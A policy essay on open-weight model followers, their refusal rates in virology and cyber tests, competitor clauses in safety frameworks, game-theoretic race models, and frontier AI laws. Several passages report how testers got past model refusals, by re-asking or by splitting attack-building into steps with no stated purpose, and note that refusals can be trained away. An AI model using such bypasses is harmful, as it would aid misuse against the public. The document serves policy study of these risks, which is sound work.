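Five of the six models with the highest virology scores refused at most slightly more than a third of the dangerous requests. The sixth, Beam, refused far more and still answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions, so an open-weight developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests without making it useless to scientists. This will stop some casual misusers, but it will not stop anyone who can retrain Beam to remove the refusals or switch to GLM-5.2.

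The percentages depend on the graders and settings. Marshall and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the same requests, still the highest rate of any open-weight model they tested.

In cybersecurity, refusals depend heavily on how a user presents the task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step and stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent this kind of work either. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

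All these tests used prompts alone, so they overstate the protection of models whose refusals a user can remove.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is right about misusers who know of such a model and can run it, but it underestimates how well safeguards protect against amateurs who would only try a famous assistant, and against misuse of capabilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

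### The case for open release

Open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or power company can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Researchers studying open weights also learned how easily refusals can be removed, which helps developers build better safeguards.

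The benefits are real, but the marginal argument applies to them too. If a follower's model adds no danger because equally capable models are already available, it also adds little capability for defenders, who could use those models too. A developer that counts only the risks its model adds can fairly count only the benefits it adds, such as a lower running cost. Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many comparable models, which would help both defenders and misusers on small budgets.

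Supporters of open models also worry about concentrated control. If only a few companies can train and inspect powerful models, everyone else must accept their prices, rules and biases, and is less able to notice when something is wrong. This is a strong reason to want good open-weight models in general, but a weaker reason to release every model, because a developer can release most of its models and withhold those that cross a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Setting the threshold too low would make the worry much more serious, since almost every useful model would eventually cross it.

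AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be dangerous in unfamiliar ways. A follower is less likely to be surprised by its model, but understanding a danger reduces it only if someone has used the lag behind the frontier to prepare.

### The lag as time to prepare

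In cybersecurity, UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act. In July 2026, it estimated this lag at four to seven months.

How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they start fixing vulnerable systems when a leader first demonstrates a new kind of attack, and each month they fix the same share of those that remain. If that share is *r*, then (1 − *r*)ᵗ of the originally vulnerable systems are still vulnerable after *t* months. The rates in the table are invented.

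| Share fixed each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 2% | 92% | 87% |

If 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems are fixed each month, a seven-month lag leaves about half as many vulnerable as a four-month lag. At 2% a month, it leaves only about 6% fewer. Software companies can sometimes distribute a patch in days, but many organisations are slow to install it. Biological defences such as new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders will often take longer, so a lag of a few months probably helps much less in biology than in cybersecurity.

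Defenders also need to know what is coming if they are to use the lag before open-weight developers catch up. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which let them start preparing before the public could use the model. If a leading developer kept such a model secret, no one outside the company would prepare during the lag.

A follower can lengthen the window by delaying its release. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, which would have reduced the number of vulnerable systems by about 11% at the fastest rate in the table and about 1% at the slowest.

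### What one follower's restraint buys

A follower that withholds its weights maintains the safety floor only until someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model. Withholding Beam's weights, for example, would barely have changed the floor in virology, because GLM-5.2 and Inkling scored higher and refused less. Withholding them might have stopped a few people who could run Beam but not a more demanding model.

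Restraint achieves more when the follower has the best open-weight model. Recent releases give a rough idea of how much:

| Model withheld | Next open-weight model at a similar level or above | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba | Weeks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GLM-5.3, in cyber | About a month |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, in cyber | Two to three months |

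The gpt-oss row relies on Transformer's account that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable safety evaluations. All three estimates assume that the other developers would have kept to the same schedule if the model had been withheld. But if they were learning from its weights, withholding it might have slowed them down.

In the invented example used earlier, one unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 0.2% to 2%, so each month without such a model prevents an expected $15 million of damage. At that rate, withholding a model like GLM-5.3 would be worth roughly $30 million to $45 million, before subtracting the benefits that users and defenders lose. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same delay would be worth a hundred times as much, so even a short delay could be worthwhile for the worst biological risks.

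The value of restraint grows quickly as more developers join in. Suppose one developer has a dangerous model ready today, and each of four rivals would independently release an equivalent one after an average of 12 months. If *k* rivals are still willing to release, the average wait for the first release is 12/*k* months.

| Developers that hold back | Average time gained |
|---|---|
| Only the first | 3 months |
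| The first and one rival | 4 months |
| The first and two rivals | 6 months |
| The first and three rivals | 12 months |
| All five | Until a new developer catches up |

The second developer to join adds one month and the fourth adds six. A follower acting alone therefore achieves the least, even though the same decision would achieve much more as part of a group.

Withholding open weights also cannot raise the safety floor above the level of the closed models. In Marshall and colleagues' July tests, four leading closed models together answered about 60% of the dangerous biology requests, although Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of those answers. In one subject area, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, most of the 52 models answered every request. If every open-weight model disappeared, a malicious user could still get many of the same answers from closed ones, but would risk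 being noticed and banned.

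## How commitments by leaders and followers affect the race

Followers can change what leaders have to do, because several leaders' frameworks contain competitor clauses, which change a developer's duties according to what its rivals do. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors' models, some of them only implied, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a comparison could let a company lower its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

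### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, which lets it lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability on four conditions:

1. Another developer's model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards.
2. The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
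4. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The fourth condition is weak because it depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. Kimi K2.5 refused 21% of dangerous biology requests in Meta's tests. If that were the rival's model, OpenAI could meet the condition by refusing 25%. The second condition is the main protection, but OpenAI decides for itself whether that condition holds, and could easily misjudge a rival's model and safeguards from outside.

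The public acknowledgement would let outsiders object, which is useful. But every other company with a competitor clause would also learn from it that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction, at least on paper. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the exception for the security of model weights described earlier. Google DeepMind has also said that some measures have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a good argument about theft, since a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to steal only one, but a weaker one about refusals in a popular assistant, which deter some amateurs whatever other companies do.

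### Two ways for safeguards to erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways competitor clauses could erode safety across the industry, one sudden and one gradual. In the sudden one, a single company defects first. If five companies may each lower their safeguards when any similar model lacks them, one careless release allows all five to do so at once. A follower is well placed to be that defector because it has the most catching up to do and may have no framework.

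The gradual one, which they call a "boiling frog" effect, is the risk creep described earlier, in which small increases add up unnoticed.

OpenAI's fourth condition, which requires a company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it cites, gives some protection against developers repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to one another. If every company were bound by it, none could use the clause to fall below the least careful developer. But that developer may have no such rule, and the others could then weaken their safeguards almost to its level.

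### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Under its 2023 framework, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to regulate.

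Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the first part, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding. At the higher thresholds, for instance, they call for security that can resist very well-resourced thieves. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow them on its own.

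Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has reversed its default for future safeguards. It used to start from a high level and could go lower if its competitors did. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when a competitor says nothing about its safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards only if it had some reason to think a rival lacked equivalent ones, so a rival's silence left the higher standard in place. The new policy applies the higher standard only when Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are safe, so without that evidence the lower standard stays in place.

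An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
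| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two promises to delay apply only at a very high level of capability. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. A follower that reaches a biological threshold does not affect either promise.

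### What one silent follower can do

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, and a follower that is about to build one has published nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic can no longer show that it is alone in the lead, so its promise to delay as the leader lapses. It also cannot show that all its competitors are safe, so its promise to delay if necessary to match them does not apply either, even if four other companies have published excellent evidence of their safety.

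This may be the normal case. The best followers are only months behind, so it is hard to be confident that nobody else will soon have a similar model. Several of them also publish little about safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is the leader can also lapse because of the delay. Its lead shrinks while it waits, and the duty ends once the lead is no longer significant. The policy does not give a number for a significant lead. If the threshold were three months, and Anthropic were six months ahead of a follower that kept working at full speed, the delay could last at most three months. If the follower could progress only half as fast without new advances by the leader to copy, the delay could last six months.

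Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it says it would strongly consider doing so in cases the appendix does not cover. It has also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to competitors. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. The company must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the decision more visible but do not require Anthropic to wait.

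### The assurance game

In what game theorists call an assurance game, everyone would rather cooperate, but only if they can count on the others to do the same. Suppose a leader and a follower must each decide whether to keep strong safeguards or drop them. The payoffs in the table are invented, and the leader's is listed first.

| | Follower holds | Follower drops |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
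| Leader drops | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both hold. The worst result for either is to hold alone, paying for safeguards and losing customers while the danger comes from the other company's model. If *p* is the leader's estimate of the chance that the follower holds:

expected payoff from holding = 4*p*

expected payoff from dropping = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A leader that knew nothing about the follower and put *p* at one half would drop its safeguards, although both companies would have preferred that both hold.

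More followers make it much harder for the leader to justify holding. If the leader gets 4 only when five independent followers all hold, it needs *p*⁵ > 2/3, so each follower must be about 92% likely to hold. Five followers who are each 90% reliable are not enough, because the chance that all of them hold is only 59%. Assuming independence may somewhat overstate the problem. If all five followed the same law or industry standard, they would tend to hold or drop together, and the leader would not need to be so sure of each one.

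The result depends on the payoffs. If the leader's safeguards prevented a lot of harm even when the follower had none, holding alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 0, and the leader should then hold regardless of what the follower did. The ASL-3 safeguards may be close to this case. Anthropic (2026), explaining the rewrite, said it had implemented them alone at a reasonable cost, and it kept them unconditionally. Security against the most capable governments is closer to the payoffs in the original table, because it costs far more and achieves little if a spy can steal an equally good model elsewhere.

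If dropping alone were worth 5, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by dropping, whatever the other does. A purely self-interested leader would then drop even if it were certain that the follower would hold, unless dropping carried a large enough penalty.

There is some evidence that people at the leading companies see the race as an assurance game. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. But employees do not set their companies' strategies, and a company gives up much less by asking for a rule that binds everyone than by holding back alone.

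### Close followers in a race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which the first team to finish builds an extremely powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

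Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the closest follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can stay behind, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ.

The follower stays behind only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so a leader that wants to win must limit its safety *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. The table shows the result when *e* is 0.5, meaning that each team considers a rival's safe victory half as good as its own.

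| Leader's advantage in skill (Δ) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A close follower makes the outcome more dangerous even though it never wins, because the leader cuts back on safety to stay ahead. More hostility between the teams has the same effect.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for followers, because a safety report usually contains both evidence of good safeguards, which can reassure a leader, and test scores that show how close the follower has come, which can alarm it.

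The model assumes that the first team to finish determines the outcome. This roughly matches the fear behind thresholds for automated AI research. It fits thresholds for biological misuse poorly, because the race continues after the first company crosses the threshold and followers' models can still do harm.

### Was the rewrite a broken promise?

Anthropic's defence of its rewritten policy essentially describes the assurance game. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, who had suggested an escape clause for this situation in a 2024 essay, led the work on the new policy.

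Another reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

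It also doubted that anyone could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If the company had kept the pause and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

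The case against the rewrite is also strong. Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. They also think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A report that admits the risk is high and explains why the company is going ahead will attract less attention.

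Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected to need it, so calling the promise broken goes a little too far. But the escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a particular rival's conduct, does not fully excuse the company. Anthropic gave up the general promise because it expected this exception to apply, but it acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

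Followers may care less about who was right about Anthropic's rewrite of its framework than about what they can now do without consequences. Williams and Freund worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them without adding anything like Anthropic's new risk reports. Meta softened its response to "critical" risk in April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite. The timing is consistent with that worry, though Meta could have had its own reasons.

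### Racing to the top

Anthropic has always hoped that competition would also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way this works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

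Frameworks themselves spread this way, and Anthropic reports that some companies have since added bioweapons filters similar to its own. Companies adopted written frameworks and the cheaper safeguards more readily than the promise to pause.

Amodei accepts that a company can push its rivals towards better safety practices more strongly if it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running one race towards safety and another towards superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. If so, a follower with good safeguards could also influence its rivals to some extent, without pushing the frontier forward. For example, Anthropic has promised to try to match any rival's safeguard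 that is better than its own and affordable, so a follower that develops one could prompt Anthropic to improve.

Leaders sometimes hold back a release even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. This is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always forces a leader to release as soon as it can.

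### Anthropic's six-week delay

A more recent case tests how much one leader can achieve alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

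The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of AI progress which suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about 5–7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Rivals' progress probably does not explain much of that gap. Lifland's assessment stresses that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. The company's existing models and staff can keep improving algorithms and preparing for the next run, which then starts later but from a better position. The group's estimates for a different measure, a waiting period before a company may use each new model in its own research, support this reading:

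| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automating nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows research itself and applies again with each new model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days. They explain that the delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

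A leader that stops work alone can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead over the closest follower, unless stopping also slows the follower. For example, if the closest rival is two months behind and keeps its pace, the world would reach the capability only two months later even if the leader stopped all its work for a year.

Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that a few months of research matter much less. If that is right, the US could slow down and still have the means to recover its lead. The argument would weaken if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing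 power and American companies did not. It also applies only to countries, so a single company that slows down can still fall behind an American rival.

The two to three days are a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. The small figure also suggests the company gave up little of its technical lead, although a later release could still cost it sales. Rivals could therefore copy the delay easily, but it is weak evidence that a leader would accept a long pause with a follower close behind.

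Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying model training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails, but agreeing that everyone should have guardrails commits a company to very little.

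### When a follower's promise is cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that doesn't lower the sender's payoff and that nobody can check or enforce. In the assurance game, a follower that plans to drop its safeguards still wants the leader to keep its own, because the follower's payoff is then 3 instead of 2. It will therefore make the same promise as an honest follower, so the leader learns nothing from the promise.

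Suppose the leader thinks a follower is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If both kinds would publish a framework, publishing one leaves the leader's estimate at 50%, below the two-thirds it needs to hold. Now suppose an outside audit passes every reliable follower and 20% of unreliable ones. A follower that passes is reliable with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, so the leader should hold.

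With five followers, this audit would not be good enough, because the chance that all five were reliable would be only 40%. To raise that chance to two-thirds, the audit would have to catch about 92% of unreliable companies. A leader with many close followers therefore needs much better evidence about each of them than a leader with only one.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. A follower could then prove that it had slowed its research as promised, and Anthropic could respond to the suspicion that it had only rescheduled training rather than delayed it. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise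 do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. The reports would not show whether a company's filters stopped misuse, so that would need separate tests.

Anthropic's policy depends on the promise that is hardest to verify, that a highly capable model's catastrophic risk is "contained". Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. If he is right, an honest follower could do everything possible and still fail to give Anthropic the evidence it asks for. Anthropic could lower its standard of evidence, but then careless followers might pass too.

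### Can a follower's promise slow a leader?

A follower's credible promise to maintain a level of safety could slow the leader by making it less afraid of being overtaken. In the race model with a skill gap of 0.1 and *e* at 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of only 0.2. If the follower commits never to go below 0.7, the leader can choose 0.8 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. The leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.4.

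But once the leader has slowed down, the follower has a strong reason to cheat. It could cut its safety to just below 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.4. A leader that saw this coming would ignore the promise unless it could detect cheating in time to respond, or unless cheating carried a heavy penalty.

A follower might also promise restraint mainly to catch up. Suppose a leader and a follower nine months behind both agree to stop at the same capability until they have certain safeguards. The leader reaches that point first and stops, while the follower can keep working for up to nine months. By then the leader may have published methods that make the safeguards easier to put in place. The follower could also rewrite its promise before it ever has to stop. The same fixed threshold can therefore set the leader back far more than the follower.

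The leader can also abuse such an agreement by demanding that followers prove they are safe, setting a standard of proof that nobody can meet, and using their failure as its reason to continue.

A follower's spending on safeguards before it reaches the threshold is better evidence of its intentions than the wording of its promise. Such spending includes building filters, hiring auditors or securing its weights while its model is still too weak to need these measures. A follower that has already spent this money also loses less by keeping its promise later.

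## Which developers the law reaches

Developers are more likely to keep their safety promises if breaking them has consequences, but most developers behind the frontier have risked little more than criticism. California and the European Union can now fine some developers that neglect their safety duties, and New York will be able to do so from 1 January 2027. These laws can make a framework enforceable, but only against the developers they cover.

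Lawmakers have decided which developers to cover based on training compute, revenue, and how the developers' models compare with the most advanced ones. None of these tests directly measures whether a model has a dangerous capability, so a developer behind the frontier can build a model that has one without falling under any of the three laws.

### The three laws

California's SB 53 sets developers' duties by training compute and revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that smaller frontier developers have lighter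 duties, such as publishing a basic report with each new model.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to register with a new state office and pay a share of its costs. The office can consider further reporting requirements.

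The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The table compares the three.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission for a model's capabilities or impact |
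| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report test results and serious incidents | Same as California, with faster incident reports | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Fines possible from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

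The European fines are set out in *Article 101* of the act, which the European Commission publishes online. The duties began a year before the fines, and models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

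### Enforcing a promise the company wrote itself

None of these laws sets a capability threshold. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both states define that risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer decides how capable a model must be to create such a risk and which tests would show it. A developer could therefore set a very lenient threshold and still comply.

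A developer can also rewrite the thresholds in its own framework. Under both laws, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule probably applied to xAI when it removed its numerical limits in June 2026. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 implies about 5 × 10²⁶ training operations, five times California's cutoff, and xAI's affiliates include SpaceX. The new framework contains no explanation for the removal, so if the change was material, xAI had to publish its reasons elsewhere.

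Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. If a developer promises that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, a model that answers 2 in 20 clearly violates that promise, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer promises only "acceptable" risk. xAI moved from the first kind of promise to the second six months after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

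California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes, so the fine would not make such a company delay a profitable launch. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general would bring bad publicity, and fines for several violations would add up, but the law probably does more to deter false statements and missing reports than to enforce a pause. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

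The state laws set a stricter baseline than many frameworks do. They exclude information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A covered developer behind the frontier can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information but not a rival's chatbot, much as if the baseline were a world without general-purpose AI.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a threshold. Under the chapter published by the European Commission, signatories define measurable capability-based tiers for each specified risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. A framework without thresholds, such as Cohere's, would not meet these terms. However, each signatory still chooses and applies its own tiers.

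The same chapter contains a large exemption for followers. A signatory need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense if a thief could download a better model instead. But the exemption does not mention domains, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous domain, as the uneven results for Muse Spark and Kimi K3 show. The exemption also covers more models each time someone releases a stronger open-weight one.

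### Europe's two definitions of the frontier

The AI Act uses both a moving threshold and a fixed one. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore drop out of this group when others improve. The European Commission's *Article 51* only presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have these capabilities, but that threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

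The two definitions roughly agreed when only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ operations, but they agree less each year because ordinary models now use that much computing power. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, consider thresholds based on capabilities, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

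The threshold was unchanged in the version of the act dated 27 July 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

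For now, a developer above the threshold can contest its status. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. Because the act defines that risk by reference to the most advanced models, the best argument for a developer behind the frontier may be that its model is less capable than those.

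The chairs wanted to go further and have the Commission state that it would enforce these duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Suppose a leader crosses a biological threshold today and a follower crosses it in a year, when the frontier has moved on. Under the chairs' reading, the leader has to manage the risk and the follower might not have to, although both models could help the same attacker. Like the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, this rule removes duties, but it doesn't require anyone to have found the earlier model safe.

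The chairs had a practical reason to keep the scope narrow, since a small regulator cannot examine hundreds of models well. They wanted 100 people in the EU's AI safety unit, but the evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office has still begun enforcement, sending its first formal requests on 24 August with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

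### How a capability slips under a compute line

Lawmakers use compute because it is one simple number that a developer can estimate before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The proxy gets worse as training methods improve.

Suppose leaders first reach a dangerous capability with *C* operations, the legal threshold is *L* operations, and the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A follower can then reach the capability without crossing the threshold after log(*C*/*L*) ÷ log(*g*) years. The table sets *C* at 5 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate for Grok 4, and uses invented values for *g*.

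| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Below California's line after | Below the EU's line after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 43 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 20 months |

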